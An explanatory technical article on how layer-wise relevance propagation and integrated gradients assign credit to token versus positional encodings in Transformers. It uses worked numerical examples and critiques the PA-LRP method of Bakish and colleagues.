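# Attributing Transformer Predictions to Position as Well as Token

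## How a Transformer receives position and how attribution methods divide credit

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same five words in a different order. Suppose a language model rates the first sentence as much more plausible than the second. An attribution method explains each rating by dividing it among the parts of the input, giving each part a number for how much it contributed. For text, researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap, with stronger colours on the words that contributed more. A heatmap can show "dog" in a stronger colour in one sentence than in the other, but because each word has only one number, it cannot show how much of that colour is due to the word and how much to its position.

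The gap matters for Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models and many image models, because a separate component, the positional encoding, supplies each word's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that a family of attribution methods leaves this component out, and they propose scoring pairs of position and token instead. Judging that proposal requires knowing where position enters the computation and how existing methods assign credit.

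### Tokens, layers and attention

A Transformer for text works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Image models cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in the small version of GPT-2, 28 in Llama-3.2-3B), and each layer updates all of them. The model then turns the final vectors into output scores called logits, such as one for every possible next token.

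A layer's two main parts are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then changes each token's vector separately. Skip connections add each part's input to its output, and normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range.

Attention multiplies the vector of each token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of the query of i and the key of j, scaled by the square root of their length d:

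s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

The softmax function turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(s_ij′)

The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Models run many copies of this computation side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices.

None of the three formulas contains a position number. In both sentences about the dog, the query for "bit" is compared with the same keys, so "bit" gets the same scores and weights. Its weighted sum of values is also the same, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. The same holds for "dog" and "man". The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so it cannot introduce a difference between the sentences either. By the last layer, each word has exactly the same vector in both sentences, and only the order of the rows differs. A classifier that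 averages the rows must therefore give both sentences the same rating.

This argument assumes that every token can attend to every other. Models that generate text have a causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. With the mask, "bit" receives information from "The dog" in one sentence and from "The man" in the other, so the model has some information about word order even without a positional encoding.

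### Four ways to encode position

The simplest encoding is a table of learned vectors. The model stores one vector P_i for each position i, up to some maximum length, and adds it to the embedding E_i of the token that stands there:

x_i = E_i + P_i

Training adjusts the table along with all other weights. The sum x_i enters the first layer, and from then on the model has one vector per token, with no record of which part came from the token and which from its position.

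The original Transformer of 2017 used the same addition but filled the table by formula, with sines and cosines. For an embedding of size D, the entries at position i are

P_i[2m] = sin(i / 10000^(2m/D))
P_i[2m+1] = cos(i / 10000^(2m/D))

Each pair of entries in the position vector turns like the hand of a clock. The first pair completes a turn every 6.3 positions, while the last takes tens of thousands. Training does not change these numbers.

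Rotary encoding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the embedding. In every layer it takes the query and the key of each token, cuts them into pairs of coordinates, and rotates each pair as a point in a plane. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, give the standard form. A query or key of length d has d/2 planes, numbered m = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1, and a token at position p turns in plane m by the angle p·ω_m, where

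ω_m = θ^(−2m/d)

and θ is a constant called the base. (The preprint of Bakish and colleagues prints the exponent upside down and without its minus sign, which would mean a division by zero in the first plane.)

An example in one plane shows what the rotation does. Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0) and the plane turns by 0.5 radians per position, which is close to the speed of plane m = 5 when the base is 10,000 and d = 128. If the query is at position 5 and the key is at position 3, the query turns by 2.5 radians to (−0.80, 0.60) and the key turns by 1.5 radians to (0.07, 1.00). Their dot product is cos(2.5 − 1.5) = cos(1) = 0.54. If both tokens move a hundred positions further, to 105 and 103, both vectors point in new directions, but the angle between them is still one radian, so the dot product is still 0.54.

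So each rotation depends on the absolute position of its token, while the attention score depends only on the distance between the two. For a full query and key at distance Δ, Zhang and colleagues write the score, before scaling, as a sum over the planes:

Σ_m [ A_m cos(ω_m Δ) + B_m sin(ω_m Δ) ]

The numbers A_m and B_m come from the contents of the query and the key, and the cosines and sines come from the distance. Content and position are therefore multiplied together, with no separate positional term. This makes it harder to divide credit between them than in a plain sum.

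A single plane also measures long distances poorly because its angle repeats. The plane in the example returns to its starting angle after 12.6 positions. Zhang and colleagues count the planes that have not yet completed a full turn at a given distance. For d = 128 and a base of ten million, that is about 53 of the 64 planes at 100 tokens and about 30 at 32,000, so distant tokens match through fewer useful planes than near ones.

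The fourth encoding, ALiBi (short for "attention with linear biases"), changes the attention scores directly. It subtracts an amount that grows with distance:

s′_ij = s_ij − m·|i − j|

Here m is a positive slope that can differ between heads. With a slope of 0.5, a token two places away loses 1 from its score and a token four places away loses 2. These penalties multiply the tokens' weights by 0.37 and 0.14 before the softmax rescales all the weights to add up to one. Bakish and colleagues describe the term as a penalty but write it with a plus sign, so their formula needs a negative slope. The relative position bias of the T5 models is similar, but it uses a learned value for each distance instead of a linear penalty.

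BERT, GPT-2 and the image classifier DeiT use learned position vectors, and the BLOOM language model uses ALiBi. RoPE has since largely replaced these encodings. Bakish and colleagues list LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and the image segmentation model SAM 2 as using it, and Zhang and colleagues call it the encoding of most modern large language models. The four models that Zhang and colleagues test, from the Qwen, Ministral and Granite families, all use RoPE, with bases between five million and a hundred million. These are open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the largest closed systems. Still, an attribution method that handles only additive encodings would not cover most language models now in use.

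### Gradient times input, and relevance that adds up

A cheap way to score an input is to multiply it by the gradient of the output, which is the rate at which the output f rises as that input rises:

R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the scores are 3 and 4, which add up to the output, 7, as a division of credit should. This fails when the function contains a product. For f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6, but each input gets a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12.

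*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how gradient times input behaves in attention, which multiplies attention scores by token vectors. Under the simplifying assumption that the scores and vectors average to zero, the total attribution after an attention head differs from the total before it by a term that depends on how the scores and vectors vary together. Because the scores are computed from the vectors, this term will seldom be zero. Normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of its input, changes the total more. The fraction that remains is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in a hundred thousand remains. In the paper's test on a Transformer that classifies handwritten digits, the summed attribution scores were almost anticorrelated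 with the output they were supposed to explain.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes the output score as the total relevance and passes it backward one layer at a time, using a fixed rule for each kind of operation. The rules should conserve relevance, meaning that the total across all units is the same in every layer. If every step does this, the scores at the input add up to the output score.

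For linear layers the usual choice is the epsilon rule. It gives each input a share in proportion to what it added. For a plain sum z = a + b, such as a skip connection computes, the share of a is

R(a) = a / (z + ε·sign(z)) · R(z)

and b gets its share in the same way. Let a = 3, b = 1 and R(z) = 8. With ε near zero, a gets 6 and b gets 2. If b is −1 instead, the sum is 2, and the shares are 12 and −4. They still add up to 8, with b now counted as evidence against.

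The constant ε, which gives the rule its name, reduces the very large shares that result when a sum nearly cancels. If a = 3 and b = −2.9, then z is only 0.1. Without ε, the shares are 240 and −232, which correctly add up to the relevance of 8 but are useless as an explanation. An ε of 0.1 halves them to 120 and −116, but they then add up to only 4, so half the relevance is lost. The same trade-off arises whenever a method divides credit between two vectors that the model adds together, because a token's number and a position's number can have opposite signs.

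Constant terms also take a share of the relevance. If a layer computes 3 + 1 plus a bias of 1 and receives a relevance of 10, the inputs get 6 and 2, and the bias keeps the remaining 2. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) follows Bach and colleagues in treating the bias as another unit of the network, and so counts this relevance as preserved. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) counts only the scores of the input tokens, which add up to the logit only if all biases are set to zero. It recommends doing this to check the code. Functions with one input and one output, such as the activation functions in the feed-forward network, pass on all the relevance they receive.

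The epsilon rule with ε = 0 is equivalent to gradient times input on a linear layer. Arras and colleagues prove this and extend the proof to the rest of the Transformer. A programmer can therefore obtain LRP scores by changing a few nonlinear steps so that the gradient treats some of their factors as constants, then running ordinary gradient times input. These changes don't affect the model's output. The choice of which factors to treat as constants remains open, and in attention it determines whether the queries and keys get any credit.

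### Two treatments of attention

A small attention step shows the two main ways to divide credit. Suppose one token attends to two others, whose values are the single numbers 4 and 8. The attention scores are 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose also that a relevance of 10 arrives at this output from the layers above.

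Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed. Attention then becomes a linear layer with coefficients 0.75 and 0.25, and the epsilon rule applies. The first value gets 3/5 of the relevance, which is 6, and the second gets 4. The attention weights get no relevance, so none reaches the attention scores, queries and keys from which the model computed them. Ali and colleagues also hold fixed the standard deviation in the normalization step. Later papers call the method CP-LRP. On two trained Transformers, its relevance scores added up to nearly the output, and Ali and colleagues put the small deviations down to biases. This test scored embeddings to which the model had already added position, so it credited the token with whatever position contributed.

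Achtibat and colleagues object that this leaves out the nonlinear part of attention, and their method, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the weights as well. At every product it gives half of the relevance to each factor. In the example the values get 3 and 2, and the weights also get 3 and 2. For the step back through the softmax, AttnLRP has a rule of its own. A score s_j whose weight a_j has received the relevance R(a_j) gets

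R(s_j) = s_j · ( R(a_j) − a_j · Σ_j′ R(a_j′) )

The first score's credit is 1.10 × (3 − 0.75 × 5) = −0.82. The second score is zero, so its credit is also zero. The −0.82 then splits in half again, between the query and the key.

| Where the relevance of 10 goes | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value (4) | 6 | 3 |
| Second value (8) | 4 | 2 |
| First attention score (1.10) | 0 | −0.82 |
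| Second attention score (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Total passed back | 10 | 4.18 |

The negative number makes sense because a higher first score would shift weight from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. But the total relevance fell from 5 at the weights to −0.82 at the scores.

Arras and colleagues point out that the softmax rule is plain gradient times input and does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues also say this, but defend the rule. Softmax produces equal weights even when all scores are zero, as if it contained a bias, and they assign the difference in relevance to this hidden bias. They report that most stricter rules can cause severe numerical instability. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless states that the AttnLRP rules conserve relevance locally. This is true of the rule for products, but it is true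 of the softmax rule only if the hidden bias counts as a recipient of relevance, and heatmaps don't show that bias.

Another odd property of the softmax rule is that the credit an individual score receives depends on an offset that has no effect on the prediction. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the weights and the output unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. However, the relevance of the two scores changes from −0.82 and 0 to −8.32 and 7.50, although the sum is still −0.82.

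The half split also depends on an equally arbitrary choice, the order of multiplication. You et al. illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program first multiplies 2 by 3 and then the result by 4, the half split gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with 3 × 4, they get 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. A multiplicative encoding such as RoPE adds another factor to the chain, and each factor's share will depend on its position in the chain.

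CP-LRP avoids the softmax problem by passing no credit through the softmax, so it ignores how the model computed its attention weights. Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP has done better in every test. Arras et al. tested both on about 28,000 sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked how high each method ranked the verb's subject. On a scale where 1 means that the subject always ranks first, AttnLRP did better on Llama-3.2-1B (0.81 against 0.53) and on the base version of BERT (0.71 against 0.64), while CP-LRP did better on the small GPT-2 (0.71 against 0.63). They could not explain why the model families differ. You et al. compared both methods with the effect of removing tokens from BERT's input and found CP-LRP closer. The verb test measures only whether the subject's token gets the credit, so a method's score does not improve if it detects that the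 model found the subject by its position.

With additive encodings, position is part of the vector from which the values are computed, so relevance reaches that vector under both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, and the choice of method affects only how much. RoPE and ALiBi change the attention scores but not the values, so CP-LRP passes no relevance to the step where position enters. AttnLRP passes some, but the standard rules treat the positional factor as a constant and assign all of that relevance to the token.

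## Dividing credit at the input: learned and sinusoidal encodings

With an additive encoding, relevance passed back through the network reaches the sum of a token's embedding and its position vector. Bakish and colleagues use a single division to split that relevance between the two. The division conserves relevance, but its result depends on a constant that doesn't affect any prediction. Integrated gradients, an older method, can avoid this problem by comparing the input with a reference, but its result then depends on the reference.

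### Position-token pairs

An attribution method needs a list of the things that can receive credit. For a text of L tokens, earlier LRP methods list only the embeddings:

S = { E_1, …, E_L }

Bakish and colleagues list position-token pairs instead. With an additive encoding, each pair holds one embedding and one position vector of the same length:

S = { (E_1, P_1), …, (E_L, P_L) }

They call the method Positional-Aware LRP, or PA-LRP, and Bakish and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The position vector in each pair is a sink, a place where relevance collects and goes back no further. (Rotary encodings need a separate sink for every layer.)

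It is debatable whether a position vector belongs on this list. DeiT cuts every image into the same number of patches and adds the same position vectors to all images, so these vectors are mathematically biases. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses the AttnLRP rules, leaves out the relevance of biases because a constant carries no information about the particular input. The same argument would exclude DeiT's position vectors. However, the pairing of patch and position vector varies from image to image. If a patch moves, a different position vector is added to it, and the model's output can change as a result.

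### One division in each dimension

Let e and p be the entries of the embedding and the position vector in one dimension, and let z = e + p. The epsilon rule then gives position

R(p) = p / (p + e + ε) · R(z)

and gives the token the same expression with e on top. With ε = 0, position receives the fraction p/(p + e) and the token receives the rest. (Bakish and colleagues print ε without the sign factor. If the sum is slightly negative, their version therefore moves the denominator towards zero instead of away from it.)

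With a token component e = 3, a position component p = 1 and a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and position gets 2. With e = −0.9, p = 1 and a relevance of 1, the sum e + p is only 0.1, so the token gets −9 and position gets 10.

The large opposing scores correctly describe two large effects that almost cancel, even though the division makes them look like a numerical accident. LRP with ε = 0 is equivalent to a modified gradient times input, so R(z) = z·g, where g is the modified gradient at z. Position therefore gets p·g and the token gets e·g. In the example g is 10, so under the modified rules the output is highly sensitive to this dimension. A reader of the heatmap may still care only about the small net effect.

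PA-LRP repeats the division in every dimension and then combines the results into one score per token. Bakish and colleagues set all negative shares to zero, then add up the remaining shares for the embedding and the position vector. Suppose a token has only the two dimensions above. Its total relevance is 8 + 1 = 9. The positive shares are 2 and 10 for position and 6 for the token, so the heatmap shows 18. The division conserves relevance, but setting the negative shares to zero doubles the total in this example.

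The final heatmap again has one number per token. Only Bakish and colleagues' "PE Only" variant, which leaves out the embeddings' relevance, shows the positional part separately.

For sinusoidal encodings, PA-LRP computes the sines and cosines once and uses them as a fixed table in place of the learned one, so the same division applies. PA-LRP stops propagating relevance at the table. Continuing back through the sine and cosine functions to the position number would not change the total.

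### Conservation without the positional share

Bakish and colleagues use the division to show that earlier methods lose relevance. Their Lemma 3.1 states that ignoring the relevance of position vectors violates conservation in models with additive encodings. The proof assumes that relevance has stayed constant from the output score f down to the sums z_i. The division then gives

f = Σ R(z_i) = Σ R(E_i) + Σ R(P_i)

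A method that reports only the embeddings' relevance therefore reports a total of

Σ R(E_i) = f − Σ R(P_i)

This differs from f unless the positional shares add up to zero, which can happen because shares may be negative. The printed proof omits this exception. In the first example above, dropping the positional share leaves 6 of the 8.

The lemma covers methods that go back through the addition and then discard the positional share. A method that stops at z and gives the whole 8 to the token satisfies conservation, but part of the credit it assigns to the token comes from position. A method that produces a heatmap over pixels has to go back through the addition, so it loses the positional share.

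Bakish and colleagues found that position received 16.75% of the total relevance in DeiT Tiny, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base, so the share does not rise or fall steadily with model size. They do not state whether these totals include the negative shares that the final heatmap removes. If they don't, a pair such as 10 and −9 would count as 10 instead of 1, and the percentages would be a poor measure of how much relevance an older method loses.

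Relevance can also go missing in many other places. AttnLRP's softmax rule violates the lemma's assumption unless a hidden bias counts as a recipient. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studies image Transformers that reduce resolution from stage to stage. AttnLRP has no published rules for some operations in these models, and a simple extension uses ordinary gradients there. With this extension, the relevance in five such models either fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew to several times its proper size. The heatmaps still did well on tests of whether their strongest point lay on the object, since a map whose total is zero still has a strongest point. Violating conservation is therefore a poor predictor of a bad heatmap, at least on that kind of test. The claim that attributing relevance to position improves explanations needs separate evidence, such as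 the tests in which Bakish and colleagues mask DeiT's patches.

### A constant that can sit in either table

Take e = 3, p = 1 and a relevance of 8 again. Now add 2 to this entry in every token embedding and subtract 2 from the same entry in every position vector. The sum is still 4 here and is unchanged for every other token and position, so the first layer receives the same numbers and the model makes the same predictions. But the entries are now 5 and −1, so the rule gives 10 to the token and −2 to position, which changes position's attributed role from supporting the prediction to opposing it.

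If the constant is c instead of 2, position receives

(p − c) / (p + e) · R(z)

This can be any number. With c = −3, position gets the whole 8. With c = 1 it gets nothing, so the older token-only methods would lose no relevance in this dimension. These results follow from the formula by arithmetic, but Bakish and colleagues do not discuss them.

In GPT-2, the change alters the logits because the model also uses the token table to compute them. It adds the same amount to every logit, so the softmax cancels it and the probabilities stay the same.

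In DeiT, the constant could move between the position table and the bias of the layer that turns patches into vectors, with a matching change to the extra token that DeiT uses to predict the class. The prediction loss is the same for every choice, so it doesn't determine where training leaves the constant. The shares of 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% therefore depend on the particular tables that training produced as well as on the functions that the models compute. It's hard to say how large this effect is without measuring it. One could subtract the average position vector from the whole position table, add it to every token, and compute the shares again, but Bakish and colleagues report no such test.

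A sinusoidal table has no free constant because a formula fixes its entries, but some of those entries are almost constant. For an embedding of size 512, the last cosine is 1 at position 0 and 0.99995 at position 100. If the token embedding's entry in that dimension is 3, position receives a quarter of the relevance at every position from 0 to 100, although the cosine gives the model practically no information about which position it is. The share that the rule assigns to position depends on the size of the positional entry, regardless of how much that entry varies between positions.

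The closest published precedent is an experiment on pixels in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1, then built a second network for the same images with values between −1 and 0, adjusting the biases of its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and outputs, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Raw gradients gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but gradient times input and LRP gave different ones because they multiply by the shifted pixel value. In an additive encoding, the position vector plays the role of the adjusted bias, except that PA-LRP also gives that vector a score.

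Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had already stated the general principle in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Under this principle, which they call implementation invariance, two networks that give the same output for every input should also give the same attributions. They argue that a network may have more parameters than it needs, so training can arrive at different parameter values for the same function depending on where it started, and explanations should not depend on which values it found. They construct two small networks that compute the same function and show that LRP scores their inputs differently. A token table plus a position table has this kind of redundancy, with one free constant for each dimension.

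### Integrated gradients

The alternative that Sundararajan and colleagues propose starts from how people assign blame. To judge what a cause contributed, people compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For a network F, the "without it" is a reference input x′, which Sundararajan and colleagues call the baseline. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

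IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The variable α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

In the earlier example of f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the scores from gradient times input added up to twice the output. Averaging the gradients corrects this. With a reference of (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ rises from 0 to 3 along the line from the reference to the input and averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. The scores now add up to 6, which equals the output.

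Averaging also helps where a function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit for the rise. Integrated gradients gives it the full 1. A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues found accurate to within 5%. Completeness provides a check on the result.

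With an additive encoding, the network receives only the sum of the token embedding e and the position encoding p, so both have the same gradient. Integrated gradients gives position (p − p′)·ḡ and the token (e − e′)·ḡ, where p′ and e′ belong to the reference and ḡ is the average of the ordinary gradients along the line from the reference to the input. PA-LRP divides credit in nearly the same way, but it uses no reference and takes a modified gradient g at a single point, which gives position p·g and the token e·g.

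Using differences from the reference removes the problem of the constant. Subtracting 2 from every position vector also subtracts it from the reference's position vector, so p − p′ stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) lists a general form of this property, called affine scale invariance. An attribution should not change when we shift or rescale an input and its reference in the same way and adjust the function to match.

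Suppose the output is 2z, so the gradient is 2 everywhere and the example's output is 2 × 4 = 8. The reference token has the entry e′ = 1, and we compare two reference positions, one with p′ = 0 and one with p′ = 1.5.

| Scores for token and position | PA-LRP | Integrated gradients, p′ = 0 | Integrated gradients, p′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables (e = 3, p = 1) | 6 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 4 and −1 |
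| Constant of 2 moved (e = 5, p = −1) | 10 and −2 | 4 and 2 | 4 and −1 |

Moving the constant changes the PA-LRP scores but not the integrated gradients. Position's score under integrated gradients does depend on the reference position, and changes from 2 to −1 when a different one is chosen. This dependence is easier to defend than PA-LRP's dependence on the constant, because each score measures what the actual position added compared with a particular reference. Readers need to know that reference to interpret the score.

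The protection also fails if the reference doesn't shift with the tables. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. If both halves of the pair have a reference of zero, position gets p·ḡ, and the constant affects its score as it does in PA-LRP. Kindermans and colleagues observed the same failure in their two digit networks. Integrated gradients gave the networks different heatmaps when the reference was a vector of zeros, but the same heatmap when it was a black image, whose pixel value shifted with the data.

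### A worked example on BERT

Practitioners were using integrated gradients to score position separately before PA-LRP. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for an open-source attribution library, applies the method to a BERT model trained to answer questions by selecting a passage from a text. BERT adds three vectors for each token: one for the word, one for its position, and one for its segment, which distinguishes the question from the text. In the tutorial, the question is "What is important to us?" and the text is "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The model correctly selects "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds".

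The tutorial's code computes integrated gradients for each of the three embedding tables, once for the start of the answer and once for the end. In the reference, padding tokens replace the ordinary words, every token belongs to segment 0, and every token stands at position 0. These are the five highest scores by word and by position for the end of the answer:

| Rank | Word embedding | Position embedding |
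|---|---|---|
| 1 | kinds, 0.49 | kinds, 0.85 |
| 2 | comma, 0.34 | humans, 0.23 |
| 3 | it, 0.33 | full stop, 0.17 |
| 4 | of, 0.29 | to (in the question), 0.17 |
| 5 | question mark, 0.25 | of, 0.14 |

The positional credit is concentrated on "kinds", the token that ends the answer. For the start of the answer, however, the highest position score, 0.50, belongs to the second half of "empower", and the correct starting token, "to", comes fifth with 0.22.

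The position score of 0.85 for "kinds" and its word score of 0.49 don't show that its position mattered more than the word itself, because the code normalizes the two types of score separately. For each type of embedding, it adds up the scores over all dimensions to get one number per token, then divides these numbers by the length of the vector they form. The squares of the scores for each type therefore add up to one. If all the raw position scores were a hundred times smaller, the table would still show 0.85. The 0.85 means that "kinds" has about 72% of the squared total among the position scores (0.85² = 0.72), against about 24% among the word scores. Integrated gradients produces raw scores that would allow a direct comparison, but the tutorial doesn't print them.

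The segment scores are missing. The tutorial's code fills their column with the word scores, so the table pairs the top tokens by segment with the top scores by word. The commentary around the tables is also unreliable. It lists "important" among the tokens with high position scores for the start of the answer, but "important" isn't in the printed top five. The text may describe an earlier run.

One user noticed that a token's separate scores for word, segment and position did not sum to the tutorial's score for its combined embedding. For the word "What", the separate scores were 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07, while the combined score was 0.3861. Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer* reproduces the 2020 exchange, in which a Captum maintainer pointed to the normalization that BERT applies after adding the three vectors. A straight line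 between two inputs before normalization is no longer straight after it, so the two calculations average the gradient over different points.

Two other features of the code make the totals differ. It scales every set of scores separately, as described above, and it uses a different reference for the combined embedding, replacing only the words with padding while segments and positions keep their actual values. The combined score therefore measures the contribution of the words in their actual places, whereas the separate scores measure the combined contribution of words, segments and positions, so the two totals would differ even with perfect arithmetic.

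### What the reference decides

If the reference puts every token at position 0, the position score of the input's first token must be zero whatever the model does, because that token is already at position 0 and p − p′ is zero in every dimension. Every word of the question has a segment score of zero for the same reason. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in images, where black pixels can never receive credit against a black reference, even if the model recognizes a blackbird by its colour.

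The reference is also unlike any text in BERT's training data, because all its tokens have the same position. Part of the difference F(x) − F(x′) may therefore reflect how the model responds to nonsense. The tutorial also defines F as the highest score that any token gets as the end of the answer. Different tokens may have the highest score at the reference, at the input and on the path between them, so the attributions explain the rise in the maximum score, which may differ from the rise in the score for "kinds".

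A comment in Captum's code mentions another possible reference, a random permutation of the position numbers. This would compare each token's actual position with another position in the same text, and the reference would use every position exactly once, as a real text does. With a single permutation, the result depends on chance, and any token that keeps its place still gets zero. Averaging over many permutations would solve both problems. Lundstrom and colleagues show that most of the method's formal properties have counterparts when the reference is a distribution of inputs. The scores then add up to the difference between F(x) and the average output over the references. For position, this would credit a token's place by comparing it with the other places the token could have occupied, which is close to what people usually mean when they ask whether word order mattered.

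Formal axioms don't settle which reference to use. Completeness, for example, holds for any reference, including one that makes the position scores useless. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a short list of axioms leaves only methods that integrate gradients along a path, and that symmetry then selects the straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in this argument. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises, but a neural network's output can fall as its inputs rise. They repaired the argument for a broad class of networks by adding another axiom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms now single out the straight line, but each fixes the kind of attribution in advance.

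Dividing credit is also difficult when a prediction needs a particular word in a particular place. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it alone limits the result. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from their reference values, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective and acknowledge that integrated gradients does not describe interactions between inputs. In "The dog bit the man", the position of "dog" matters because of the word there, so giving position and token separate scores means dividing their joint effect by convention.

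## Dividing credit inside attention: rotary encodings and distance biases

RoPE combines token and position in a product, and Bakish and colleagues split the credit equally between the two. For ALiBi, which adds a positional term to each attention score, they divide credit in proportion to the size of each term, as they do for learned vectors. Relevance can reach either encoding only through the attention scores, so PA-LRP builds on AttnLRP here and could not use CP-LRP.

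### From the attention score to the rotation

In each layer, the model multiplies the query q_i and the key k_i of the token at position i by the same matrix M_i:

q̃_i = M_i q_i and k̃_i = M_i k_i

M_i contains one 2×2 rotation block for each plane and zeros everywhere else. For a head of size 128, it has 16,384 entries, at most 256 of them nonzero.

AttnLRP passes relevance back to the scores and then gives half of each score's relevance to the rotated query and half to the rotated key. PA-LRP applies the same product rule once more, to the multiplication by M_i:

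R(M_i) = ½ R(q̃_i) + ½ R(k̃_i)

The other halves go to the unrotated query and key, and from there back to the token. Every token has both a query and a key, so its position receives credit from the tokens it attends to and from the tokens that attend to it.

In the small attention step used earlier to compare CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the first attention score received a relevance of −0.82. If that model used RoPE, the rotated query and the rotated key would get −0.41 each. Half of each amount, about −0.21, would then go to the corresponding rotation. Position would receive −0.41 in total, and the unrotated query and key would share the other −0.41.

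The equation for R(M_i) has a matrix on the left and vectors on the right, so it gives only the rotation's total relevance. The full product rule would also divide this total among the matrix entries. For example, if a rotation with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8 is applied to a query of (3, 1) in one plane, the first rotated coordinate is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. If that coordinate has a relevance of 10, the rotation's half is 5, which divides into 9 for the cosine entry and −4 for the sine entry. With a rotation angle of zero and the same relevance, the cosine entry gets 5 and the sine entry gets 0. The total is 5 in both cases, but a later step that deletes negative entries would leave 9 in the first case and 5 in the second.

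### One sink per layer

Because RoPE enters in every layer, PA-LRP gives each token a separate positional sink for each of the K layers:

S = { (E_i, (P_i1, …, P_iK)) : i = 1, …, L }

Here P_ik is the rotation matrix of position i in layer k, written out as one long vector. The rotation is the same in every layer if the model uses one base throughout, but the relevance that reaches it differs. The score shown for token i adds the positive parts of everything collected:

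R_i = Σ_d R(E_i[d])⁺ + Σ_k Σ_d R(P_ik[d])⁺

The raised plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. Bakish and colleagues argue that with separate sinks, negative relevance in the final layers cannot cancel positional credit from other layers. If one positional entry receives 2 in an early layer and −2 in a late one, a single sink would add these to zero, while separate sinks keep the 2. Separate sinks did better than a single one in Bakish and colleagues' masking tests.

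Separate sinks also bias the comparison between token and position. Token relevance is propagated back through all the layers to one embedding vector, where contributions from different layers can cancel before the filter removes the negative ones, whereas positional relevance from different layers never cancels. If an entry received 1 and −1 alternately across the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, its net relevance would be zero, but its positional score would be 14. A large positional score may therefore reflect many opposing contributions, and deeper models have more contributions to add.

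### Conservation with a multiplied position

Lemma 3.2 of Bakish and colleagues states that the PA-LRP rules conserve relevance in models that encode position inside attention. The proof begins by assuming that ordinary LRP conserves relevance all the way from the output to the token embeddings. It then adds the positional sinks and concludes that the output's relevance equals the tokens' relevance plus the relevance in all the sinks:

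R(output) = Σ_i R(E_i) + Σ_k Σ_i R(P_ik)

The proof uses the same symbol for the tokens' relevance in the assumption and in the conclusion. If the symbol meant the same quantity in both places, the tokens would already account for the whole output, and the sinks would have to add up to zero. The conclusion makes sense only if the tokens' share shrinks by the amount that the sinks receive. Suppose that ordinary LRP assigns 10 to the tokens, and the sinks receive 2. The tokens' share must then be 8. Adding the sinks' 2 to the tokens' 10 from an unmodified AttnLRP run would give a total of 12 instead of 10.

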